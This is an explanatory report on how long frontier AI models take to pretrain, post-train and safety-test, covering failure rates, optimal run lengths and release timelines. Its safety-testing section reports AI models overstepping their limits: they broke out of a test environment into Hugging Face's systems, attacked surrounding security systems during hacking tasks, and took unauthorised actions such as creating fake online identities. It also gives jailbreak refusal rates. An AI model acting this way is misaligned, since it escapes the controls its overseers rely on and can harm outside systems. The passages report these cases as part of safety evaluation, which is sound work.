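The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, at about 3.7 days per trillion. The usual formula gives the compute as 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, which required each chip to average about 340 trillion operations per second. The 54-day figure is based on all the chips working throughout. If some sat idle during repairs and DeepSeek didn't count those hours, the run took longer than 54 days.

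Pretraining Llama 3.1 405B took longer than the 54 days often reported. That figure comes from Meta's log of interruptions, which covers a 54-day stretch of pretraining, but later papers, including *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), treat it as the length of the whole run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the model's training at 30.84 million chip-hours, or 78 days on 16,384 chips. Meta's own figures support the longer estimate. At the 400 trillion operations per second that each chip achieved, 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP takes 67 days, or about 74 if interruptions took up a tenth of the time. Meta also used fewer chips for part of the run, so it may have lasted even longer.

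### What interruptions cost

A large run stops every few hours. The chips all work on the same step and have to exchange results before starting the next one, so a single failure can halt thousands of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training stopped 466 times in a 54-day period. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for firmware upgrades or changes to the settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A chip that slows down without failing is harder to find and can hold back thousands of others.

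Even so, Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Software handled nearly all the stops, and staff had to do significant work by hand only three times.

The main protection is to save checkpoints regularly and resume from the latest one. Saving takes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* expresses the share of time lost as:

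share lost = s/t + Nλt/2

Here, s is the time each save takes, t is the time between saves, N is the number of chips and λ is the failure rate per chip. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which is why the second term includes a 2. The loss is smallest when t = √(2s/Nλ). For Llama 3.1, Epoch AI estimated that saving took about 2.5 seconds and that each chip failed once every 50,000 hours. With those values, the best interval is about four minutes and the loss is 2.1%.

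That figure understates the total time lost because the formula omits the time needed to restart. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reloading a checkpoint takes five minutes, which would add 2.7% over 419 failures. Finding faulty machines and doing maintenance also took time. If Meta lost a full 10%, it lost an average of 17 minutes to each of the 466 stops.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, later did better. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 97% effective time over a three-month job on 9,600 chips, so interruptions took up less than three days. The system can save its progress after every step, adding less than 0.9% to the training time, because it keeps backups on other machines in the cluster instead of in remote storage. It also keeps spare machines ready. When it can't identify the faulty machine, it removes the whole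 group of suspected machines and continues training.

Some faults still take hours to find. The ByteDance team spent over an hour and a half diagnosing one job that had frozen without an error message. In another case, a chip was silently producing wrong results, and the team needed more than eight hours of stress tests to identify the faulty machines.

Failures were a much bigger problem a few years ago. When Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips, it logged over 40 interruptions in two weeks, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). That is roughly one for every 8,000 chip-hours, compared with one unexpected stop for every 50,000 on Llama 3.1. Teams also used to lose more work at each stop. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a run that lost a lot of progress by restarting from old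 checkpoints. A month later, the same developers trained a 123-billion-weight model with more frequent saves and lost much less.

*TrainMover* (2024) cites a similar improvement from Meta's figures. A job on 1,024 chips ran for 7.9 hours on average before failing, and the Llama 3 job on about 16,000 chips ran for 2.7 hours. The Llama 3 job used about 16 times as many chips but failed only about three times as often.

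Larger clusters will fail more often. At Llama 3.1's failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 30 minutes, and a cluster of a million chips every three minutes. Failures are still an unlikely reason for keeping runs short, because Epoch AI doesn't expect them to limit training. If each chip's state is also stored in the memory of other chips, saving takes about a third of a second, and a million-chip cluster would need only about 480 spare eight-chip machines.

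### Are runs getting longer?

Pretraining runs grew longer for several years. Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out. It also attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The two figures are only roughly consistent, because if compute grows 4.2-fold a year, run lengths growing 1.4-fold a year explain just under a quarter of that growth.

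Epoch AI's trend line for the length of training runs reaches 8.6 months in May 2027. This implies about four months in early 2025 and just over seven months in November 2026. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, fits the line well, with an estimated run of three to five and a half months.

Outsiders' 2026 estimates usually put the largest runs at three to four months, about half of what the trend predicts. These are guesses, but other evidence also suggests shorter runs. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic's best internal pretraining loss improved three times between August and November. If each run took seven months, Anthropic would have had to overlap several of them to improve that often.

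A likely reason pretraining runs aren't longer is that the leading developers acquired chips quickly enough not to need the extra time. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. Training compute has usually grown at about that rate, so the company could keep pace without lengthening its runs. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

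Forecasts of when runs will reach a given length are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects year-long runs around 2029 if the trend continues, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. Simply extending the other trend line gives 2028. If the slowdown in 2026 is real, both dates are too early.

### The best length for a run

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates when a developer with a fixed budget should start training to get the best model it can by a fixed date, T. If the developer waits, it can buy better chips but has less time to use them.

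Let S be the start date, and let the computing power that a dollar buys grow as H₀e^(gS). The total computation per dollar by the deadline is:

F = H₀e^(gS) × (T − S)

To find the best start date, differentiate with respect to S and set the result to zero:

dF/dS = H₀e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g

The best run therefore lasts 1/g years, regardless of the deadline or budget. If the planned run is longer than that, starting a day later is better, because the wait improves the chips by a larger percentage than it shortens the run. If the planned run is shorter, starting a day earlier is better.

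Better algorithms are another reason to wait, and their growth rate adds to that of hardware. Epoch AI's later estimates are that algorithmic progress makes a given amount of compute three times as effective each year, and that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold. That gives:

L = 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1/(1.099 + 0.300) = 0.715 years ≈ 8.6 months

The 90% interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because estimates of algorithmic progress range from twofold to sixfold a year. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best run length would be 1/(ln 10 + ln 1.35) = 0.384 years, or about 4.6 months. That rate is more than three times the current estimate but would shorten the run by only a little under half, because the formula uses logarithms.

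A run whose length is far from the optimum can still achieve most of the best possible result. A run of length L achieves gL × e^(1 − gL) of the maximum. If the optimum is 8.6 months, a run half as long achieves 82% of the maximum, and a run of three and a half months achieves 74%. With a shorter run, the developer can also use its money and staff on something else until the run starts. Even if the theory is right, other considerations can easily outweigh the benefit of training for the optimal length.

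### Budgets that grow and chips that arrive mid-run

The 2022 analysis used a slower rate of algorithmic progress, about 1.7-fold a year, from a study of image recognition. Hardware improved about 1.3-fold a year, and spending on training runs rose about 2.8-fold a year. Sevilla and colleagues combined these rates in several ways.

| What grows over time | New chips during the run? | Best length |
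|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | No | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | Yes | 10.2 months |

A growing budget shortens the best run if the developer has to buy all its chips at the start, since waiting gives it more money to spend. If it can add chips during the run, it can start early and still spend later budgets on the same run. Without algorithmic progress, rising budgets then no longer shorten the best run, and its length returns to 3.6 years.

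Sevilla and colleagues added the 10.2-month case in May 2026, crediting Sebastian DeLorenzo with developing it. It assumes that the developer can add chips but has to keep the algorithms it started with. Because the budget is growing, much of the computing power arrives late in the run, when those algorithms are most out of date. This makes an early start less attractive, so the best run is shorter than the 1.2 years for hardware and algorithms alone. With h, b and a as the growth rates of hardware, budgets and algorithms, the best length L satisfies:

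(1 + a/(b + h)) × hL + ab/(b + h)² × (e^((b + h)L) − 1) = 1

This equation has to be solved numerically. The new case also casts some doubt on the 8.6-month figure. Epoch AI left rising budgets out of that estimate because developers can add chips mid-run, but budgets still matter when algorithms are improving. With threefold algorithmic progress, 1.35-fold hardware progress and the 2022 growth in budgets, the equation gives about 6.6 months.

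However, developers can improve some of their methods during a run, which makes longer runs more attractive. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar et al., 2026) describes a better way of mixing documents, introduced before the last phase of training. The loss then varied 2.4 times less from step to step, although the data changed at the same time. A newer version of the training software also made the run about 5% faster. Wan and colleagues at ByteDance describe a 1,000-chip job that restarted 27 times in ten days, partly so that engineers could install faster code. A new tokenizer or a different network design is much harder to introduce mid-run, so the best run length is probably between the best lengths for fixed and for fully upgradable algorithms.

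Uncertainty favours shorter runs, because a developer that commits its chips for a year can't respond to an unexpected advance. Renting also favours shorter runs, because a company that needs only a small part of the available chips can wait, then rent a lot of them for a short time.

Trinity Large comes close to this case, although Arcee AI's budget set the length of the run. The company could pay for just over 30 days on its 2,048 B300 chips, and the run took 33 days. Atkins told VentureBeat that the previous generation of chips would have needed two to three months, by which time other companies would have moved on to new models. His concern about obsolescence is similar to the reasoning in the theory.

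### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

Students in a research programme with Epoch AI tested the theory in 2023 and concluded that it does not describe how developers behave. They were more than 95% confident of this for past runs and 85% for future ones.

They objected to two assumptions in particular. The theory assumes that hardware improves steadily, but new chips arrive only every year or two, so a developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks will usually get the same chips. The theory also counts the full price of the chips against one run, although the developer can use them for years afterwards. This exaggerates the cost of buying chips shortly before a deadline. If a company could rent any number of chips for any length of time, the theory would imply that it should wait until the last moment and train almost instantly, which is impossible.

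The students then looked at 746 past runs, but most had no recorded length, and only 95 were usable for most of the tests. The longest run took six months, in 2019. That ruled out only the strictest version of the limit, which was 5.4 months under their estimates.

The data showed little sign that developers were trading run length against better hardware. On average, their chips were 2.54 years old and delivered about half the computation per dollar of the best available. If developers faced the trade-off in the theory, longer runs should have used less cost-effective chips than shorter runs in the same year. The students found no such pattern except in 2016, when they had data on only four runs. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the students that progress was too hard to predict for anyone to plan around it.

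They also found that longer runs got more computation per dollar, which suggests that many developers could have saved money by training for longer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the theory calculates computation per dollar as run length times the chips' cost-effectiveness. Run lengths varied by several orders of magnitude, so a strong correlation was almost inevitable.

The sample is also a poor guide to the frontier in 2026. The students counted runs as "large" from 10²⁰ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute used in a large run in 2026. Leading developers have since moved to new chips much faster, as they did with Blackwell in 2025. But the objections about jumps in hardware and reusable chips apply to these developers too.

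Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's chief executive, later replied that the argument was still convincing as an upper limit, but agreed that it doesn't describe the whole decision. Developers mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later. But he expected the limit of about a year to restrict them as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

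Sevilla and the student critics both considered the upper limits plausible, so they disagree less than it seems. Runs of three to four months are well below those limits, so competition or a shortage of chips probably determines their length. The theory would matter more if developers wanted to train for most of a year, or if algorithmic progress sped up enough to lower the limit to three or four months.

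### Why more chips can't shorten a run without limit

A developer can train the same model sooner by using more chips. How much time this saves depends partly on the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The chips divide each batch between them, so a larger batch lets more chips work at once. The run also needs fewer adjustments.

Meta started Llama 3.1 405B with a batch of 4 million tokens, which made early training more stable. It soon doubled the batch to 8 million, and after 2.87 trillion tokens it doubled it again to 16 million. The whole run took about 1.15 million steps, less than a third of what the original batch size would have required.

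A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the weights should change. Beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, the extra accuracy barely reduces the number of steps the model needs, so most of the additional computation is wasted. The critical batch size increases as the model improves, which is one reason developers enlarge the batch during a run.

This limit can vary a lot. Trinity Large's final batch was 134 million tokens, eight times as large as Llama 3.1's, and the whole run took only about 140,000 steps. An earlier rule of thumb from Zhang and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI, would have suggested about 29 million tokens for the amount of data Trinity Large was trained on. According to Sirovatka and colleagues, the run's optimizer, Muon, works with larger batches than the more common AdamW.

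If the batch size stays fixed, each extra chip speeds up training by less. Each chip has less text to process per step, but the chips still have to share their results before the next step can begin. When Meta doubled its cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 chips and kept the batch at 16 million tokens, utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. Training became about 1.86 times as fast, not twice.

Developers can also split the network itself, either by giving different layers to different chips or by dividing the large multiplications within a layer among chips. Both methods add communication. Splitting by layer can leave chips waiting for the output of earlier layers, and splitting the multiplications requires chips to exchange results many times in every step. If the pieces become too small, each chip also spends more time reading from its own memory than calculating.

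Epoch AI estimates that these costs become severe at about 2×10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run. A one-month run would reach that point with a smaller model, because it would need about three times as many chips at once for the same amount of compute. More aggressive increases in batch size could raise the limit to about 3×10³⁰ FLOP.

Each step also has a minimum duration, because signals take time to travel between chips. Epoch AI assumes four rounds of communication per layer, at nine microseconds each. For Llama 3.1's 126 layers, that comes to about 4.5 milliseconds, while the actual steps took around six seconds. At the minimum, the whole run would have taken under an hour and a half, though no realistic cluster could do the arithmetic that fast. Epoch AI estimates that this delay limits a three-month run to about 2×10³¹ FLOP.

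The largest known runs are well below all these limits. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, several times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, in about 19 days. But developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, and new sites are slow to build, so training for three months on part of a cluster can make sense even when the whole cluster could finish in three weeks.

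## How long does post-training take?

Developers typically release a model one to five months after finishing its base model. That time includes both post-training and safety testing, and developers rarely publish how long each took. The post-training runs can be much shorter, and in open projects they often total less than two weeks.

| Model | Base model finished | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
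| Llama 3.1 405B | After 18 April 2024 | 23 July 2024 | Under 96 days |
| GPT-4.5 | Around September 2024 | 27 February 2025 | About 5 months |
| GPT-5.5 | By 24 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | At least 30 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By August 2026 | 9 November 2026 | About 3 months or more |

The Claude row assumes that Fable 5.2 shares a base with Anthropic's internal August model. That model's capability score was already within four points of Fable 5.2's, so Anthropic had probably done a lot of post-training by August and finished the base model earlier still. Anthropic's own release notes list the launch on 9 November. (机器之心 puts it in September, which would cut the minimum gap to about a month, but the release notes are first-hand.)

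### From base model to release candidate

Yann Dubois, who co-leads OpenAI's Post-training Frontiers team, described the usual post-training steps for open models in a 2026 interview (*OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, thetranscriptdesk). He declined to give OpenAI's own recipe.

The first step is usually midtraining. Pretraining covers nearly everything on the internet, including advertisements and forum chatter. Midtraining gives more weight to data that resembles what the finished model should produce, such as Wikipedia articles and code on GitHub.

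Supervised fine-tuning comes next and quickly brings the model close to the desired behaviour. But Dubois says a model trained only this way won't outperform the people whose answers it imitates. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to make things up. If an example answer cites a research paper that wasn't in the model's earlier training data, fine-tuning trains the model to give citations it has no basis for.

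RL usually follows fine-tuning, because there is nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds at a task. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but for open-ended work a person or another model may have to judge which of two answers is better. The RL stage has grown. Dubois's early project, Stanford's Alpaca, fine-tuned a model on about 50,000 examples, while he estimates that the RL stage of models like Kimi and DeepSeek uses closer to a million.

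Developers may then combine several variants into one model. They can merge their weights, as the K2 Team did before supervised fine-tuning, or use distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

These steps can make up for a smaller base model. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow writes that GPT-4o and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 but performed as well or better, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the sizes. tmychow credits better data late in training, synthetic examples of instructions, and training on human and AI feedback.

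Developers spend much of the remaining time finding and correcting problems. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, each a set of tasks with its own scoring. 机器之心 reports that a scoring mistake in one environment can make a model's behaviour worse. Faulty environments contributed to some of Anthropic's recent alignment incidents. A developer that finds such a fault late may have to fix the environment and repeat part of the training.

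Some corrections also conflict with each other. Dubois gives the example of a user who asks for a change to a file but mistypes its name. A model trained to follow instructions exactly may edit the wrong file, while one trained to guess what people mean may ignore an instruction the user did intend.

### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each using the best model from the round before. People compared pairs of the model's answers, and Meta used their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers automatically. The current model then generated usually 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and Meta kept the one the reward model scored highest.

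Meta fine-tuned the model on the selected answers and other examples. It then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement learning loop. Next, it averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings. People judged the new model's answers, and the next round began.

The six rounds had to run in sequence, because people can't judge a model's answers before the model exists. More chips would have shortened the training within each round but not the human work.

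Meta started post-training Llama 3 405B before pretraining had finished. When it launched the smaller Llama 3 models on 18 April 2024, it said the 405B model was still training and published scores for an unfinished checkpoint, including scores for a version it had already post-trained. Staff could therefore find problems with their data and methods while pretraining continued. If Meta had waited for the finished base model, the six rounds of post-training would have averaged at most 16 days each, even with no time for final testing.

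### How long the runs take in open projects

Open developers give more precise figures for the training runs.

| Model | Post-training run | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL on 512 H800 chips | 8 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Training on 512 H800 chips | 3 days |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | All post-training | About 9 days |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Extra RL on 224 H100 chips | 21 days |
| K2 Team's largest model | RL, then supervised fine-tuning | 13 days |

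DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental model, with RL alone and used its outputs to help prepare the training data for R1, so the two runs add up to about 11 and a half days. None of these times includes the time spent writing tasks, collecting examples or deciding what to fix, and a frontier developer has many more skills to train.

RL is hard to speed up with more chips, because the model has to attempt a batch of tasks before its weights can be adjusted, and the adjusted model should attempt the next batch. Long tasks make each step slower. If one attempt at a programming task takes an hour, the step can take at least that long, and 500 such steps would take three weeks. Pretraining steps for Llama 3.1 took about six seconds each. The model also learns less per token from long tasks. Dubois points out that often only the end of an attempt shows whether it succeeded, so it's hard to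 tell which of the model's many actions helped.

### How OpenAI puts a release together

OpenAI divides post-training between vertical and horizontal teams. Vertical teams improve the model for particular uses, such as coding. Horizontal teams work on skills that matter in all uses, such as following instructions, calling other software and adjusting reasoning time.

Dubois's team does some of the horizontal work and also decides which improvements go into the final run. It gives the other teams experiments that resemble the final run, so they can test their changes beforehand. It then runs it on a very large number of chips and tries to make the model behave consistently across subjects.

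The teams can work separately, so a release doesn't have to wait for all of them. Dubois says perhaps half the vertical teams get their improvements into one model and the other half into the next. This helps explain how OpenAI can release models a few weeks apart even if a single improvement takes months. So the release date may depend more on when OpenAI chooses to collect the improvements than on how long each one took.

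Dubois says a cycle of changes and tests can take months in the earlier stages of model development and days in the last ones. Teams therefore often try an idea in post-training first and build it into earlier stages if it works.

People are still a bottleneck. Dubois says in thetranscriptdesk's transcript that few people have the expertise to extend RL to a new field, so OpenAI has to choose which fields to do first. Checking the results is also getting harder as models overtake most human judges in some subjects. A large part of his team works on using models as judges, which could save a lot of human time, but only if the judgements are reliable.

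### GPT-5.5: a month from base model to release

GPT-5.5 had one of the shortest known gaps between pretraining and release. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the company had finished pretraining the base model, code-named Spud, and expected to have a "very strong model" in "a few weeks". The news first appeared in The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* summarizes it.

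OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. It is fairly certain that this model was previously called Spud, because Dubois's interviewer called it the former Spud and Dubois didn't correct him. *OpenAI Raises $122 Billion, Kills Sora and Reveals a Model Called Spud* (Law, 2026) dates the end of Spud's pretraining to 24 March, 30 days before the release. That may only be the date of The Information's report, so pretraining could have ended days or weeks earlier.

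Thirty days is very little time for OpenAI to do midtraining, fine-tuning, RL, repeated corrections and safety testing one after another. The K2 Team logged 13 days of RL and fine-tuning for a far smaller model. OpenAI released GPT-4 more than six months after its training ended, partly because of safety work.

Some of the post-training work on GPT-5.5 must therefore have started before pretraining ended, unless the memo was sent well after that. OpenAI could have prepared its RL tasks, example answers and training software on earlier models, since these can be reused with a new base model. It could also have post-trained unfinished checkpoints, as Meta did with Llama 3.

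Some evidence suggests that RL started early. On 11 March, Altman said that OpenAI was training a model at its Abilene site, and SemiAnalysis later claimed that the training there was RL, not pretraining. Altman didn't name the model, but if it was Spud and SemiAnalysis is right, Spud's RL was under way at least 43 days before release. OpenAI had either finished the base model by then or was running RL on an unfinished version.

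OpenAI also needed a lot of computing power after pretraining. The Decoder reports that the company decided to close its video app, Sora, to free up capacity for Spud and other priorities. The extra chips could have gone to RL, to serving the finished model, or both.

Dubois didn't say how long GPT-5.5 took, but he recalled that staff were very excited about the model, then less so, then happy again once users liked it. Staff had evidently tried early versions for long enough to change their minds, which fits better with several weeks of overlapping work than with a candidate that appeared shortly before launch.

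### What post-training added to GPT-4o

Post-training can improve a model by as much as a new base model does. OpenAI's releases from May 2024 to April 2025 are the clearest example. 机器之心 gives their pretraining losses and scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | ECI, Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
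| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points in 11 months while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a much better base model, but it scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o and 12 lower than o3. Where a model has a score on both indexes, the two differ little. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on its own ECI.

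*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to RL. RL probably wasn't the only cause, because o3 may have had a different base model and OpenAI had nearly a year to improve its other post-training methods.

Some of the gain also comes from letting the model write more before it answers. *How Well Does RL Scale?* argues that the gain from RL at a fixed output length is too small to drive AI progress. On that view, part of o3's improvement comes from compute spent in training, and the rest takes extra compute every time somebody uses the model.

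GPT-5.5 seems to have improved in both ways. Dubois says it is about twice as fast on most tasks, and that his colleagues train models to reach the same accuracy with less thinking. He also says larger base models usually need fewer reasoning tokens anyway, and GPT-5.5 had a new base. Its speedup is therefore weaker evidence of RL's effect than a similar gain on an old base would be.

### One base model, several releases

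Anthropic's Sonnet models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 upgrade and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which have the same pretraining loss, scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Most of the improvement came with Claude 3.7, the first of the three that could reason at length before answering.

Over 84 days in 2026, Anthropic raised its score from 169.9 with Fable 5 to 174.6 with Fable 5.1. The loss barely changed, so most of that gain probably came from post-training too.

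DeepSeek's releases are easier to trace because the company names its base models. It built four releases on the base of DeepSeek-V3:

| Release | Date | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 65 |

DeepSeek spent 54 days pretraining its base model, but had to do it only once. Olmo 3.1 took even less new work. The Olmo team continued its best RL run for three weeks and released the result 22 days after Olmo 3.

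In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without a better base. For 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights, he measured how well their base models predicted text written after all of the models' knowledge cutoffs. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss.

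At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that improvement didn't require a lower loss. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code or web text, which makes it less likely that a growing emphasis on code in pretraining explains the rise at a fixed loss.

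The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 was more than three times as fast as Ivanov's estimate of 6.9 points a year. This is partly because he studied only reasoning models, so his estimate leaves out the large one-time gain from teaching a model to reason and measures only the slower progress afterwards. He is also unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models such as GPT and Claude.

If it does, a developer could stop pretraining for a while and still release noticeably better models. Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks might therefore have little effect on its releases at first. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that in the longer term, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier RL, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

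### RL's growing share of the compute

DeepSeek-V3's post-training took about 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million training chip-hours, or 0.2%. On the 2,048 chips used for pretraining, that would be less than two and a half hours. DeepSeek's figure excludes the training of an internal reasoning model whose outputs were used to help train V3.

Other developers, and DeepSeek itself, have since reported much larger shares.

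| Model | Released | Post-training compute compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5.5% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100%, for RL alone |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | More than 10% |

The R1 figure compares V3's pretraining with 147,000 chip-hours, which include R1-Zero and the preparation of examples. The Grok 4 figure, the least precise of the four, comes from a chart xAI showed at the launch. OpenAI was also increasing its RL, and said it trained o3 with about ten times as much compute as o1. The leading companies haven't published comparable shares for their 2026 models.

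RL can take a much larger share of the time than of the compute. DeepSeek's RL runs for R1-Zero and R1 used about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining but lasted more than a fifth as long, because they used a quarter as many chips.

Developers could increase RL without adding much to total compute while RL's share was small. Ten times as much post-training would have added less than 2% to DeepSeek-V3's total compute. For a model that already splits its compute equally between pretraining and RL, a tenfold increase in RL would make the total 5.5 times as large. *How Well Does RL Scale?* expected progress from larger training runs to slow for this kind of reason, since pretraining compute had also stopped growing quickly. OpenAI's pretraining loss then fell steeply in 2026, so the company had another way to improve its models even if increasing RL further required much more compute.

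## How long does safety testing and approval take?

Safety testing has taken from a few days to several months. GPT-4 came out more than six months after OpenAI finished training it, while some testers of OpenAI's 2025 models reportedly had less than a week. In 2026, safety problems delayed one OpenAI release, cancelled another and interrupted the company's training runs.

### What testers look for

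Some tests measure how much harm a model could do or help someone else do. The Frontier Model Forum describes one design in which novices attempt the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare their success rates. OpenAI uses both automated benchmarks and experts to test hacking ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and it found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

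Alignment tests check whether a model stays within its instructions when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a 2026 failure in which the company's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI based an alignment test on this failure, giving models very hard hacking tasks and watching whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

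Testers also attack the safeguards, which are the model's trained refusals and the separate programs that monitor for misuse. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Developers run most of these tests themselves but give some outsiders early access. For example, Epoch AI and METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release. Government institutes also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Mythos 5 took most of these actions.

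The developer usually makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Company leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. A model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

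### Which tests have to wait for the final model?

Before a model exists, its developer can write tests and decide what results would be unacceptable. It can also reuse old material, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra with jailbreaks from previous test periods.

Tests for dangerous capabilities can start on unfinished checkpoints. If an early version can already break into well-protected systems, the developer knows it needs stronger protections and can start on them while training continues. If the early version fails, that is only weak evidence about the final model, because later training may add the missing ability. The company safety policies that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* therefore often provide for tests during training as well as before and after deployment.

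Tests of refusals and alignment depend more on having the final version of the model. A late round of reinforcement learning can change how a model responds to instructions without changing its knowledge, so earlier results may no longer hold. Testers also can't properly attack the full set of safeguards until all the parts work together.

Outside testers often don't get the final model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions of GPT-4 but not the released version. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) quoted a former employee who called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were basically identical to the released models. Testing a near-identical checkpoint may be good enough for capabilities,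 but it is less reassuring for alignment, where a small change in training can matter.

Developers can test point releases faster because they already have results for a closely related model. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI wanted automated tests to keep up with frequent updates made without full retraining, supplemented by in-depth reviews. Automated tests can run in parallel on many chips, but a trial with novices takes longer because staff have to recruit people and wait for them to finish.

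### From six months to a few days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, between 195 and 225 days later. More than 50 outside experts tried to make it misbehave during that time. The gap is an upper limit on the testing time, since OpenAI was also improving the model and preparing the product.

By April 2025, OpenAI was giving some staff and outside groups only days for tests that had once taken months, according to the Financial Times. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days could easily miss such a capability, although testers in 2025 had better tools and knew more about what to look for.

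For Astra, the dates are more precise.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out "Critical" hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some RL training |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large RL run |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is at the Critical level but safe enough to release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |

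Astra came out 27 days after the first announcement. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on the day of that announcement that OpenAI would expand its safety testing and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. The delay may have been shorter or longer than 27 days, because OpenAI would have spent some of that time on testing anyway, and the training pause may have held the model up before 7 August.

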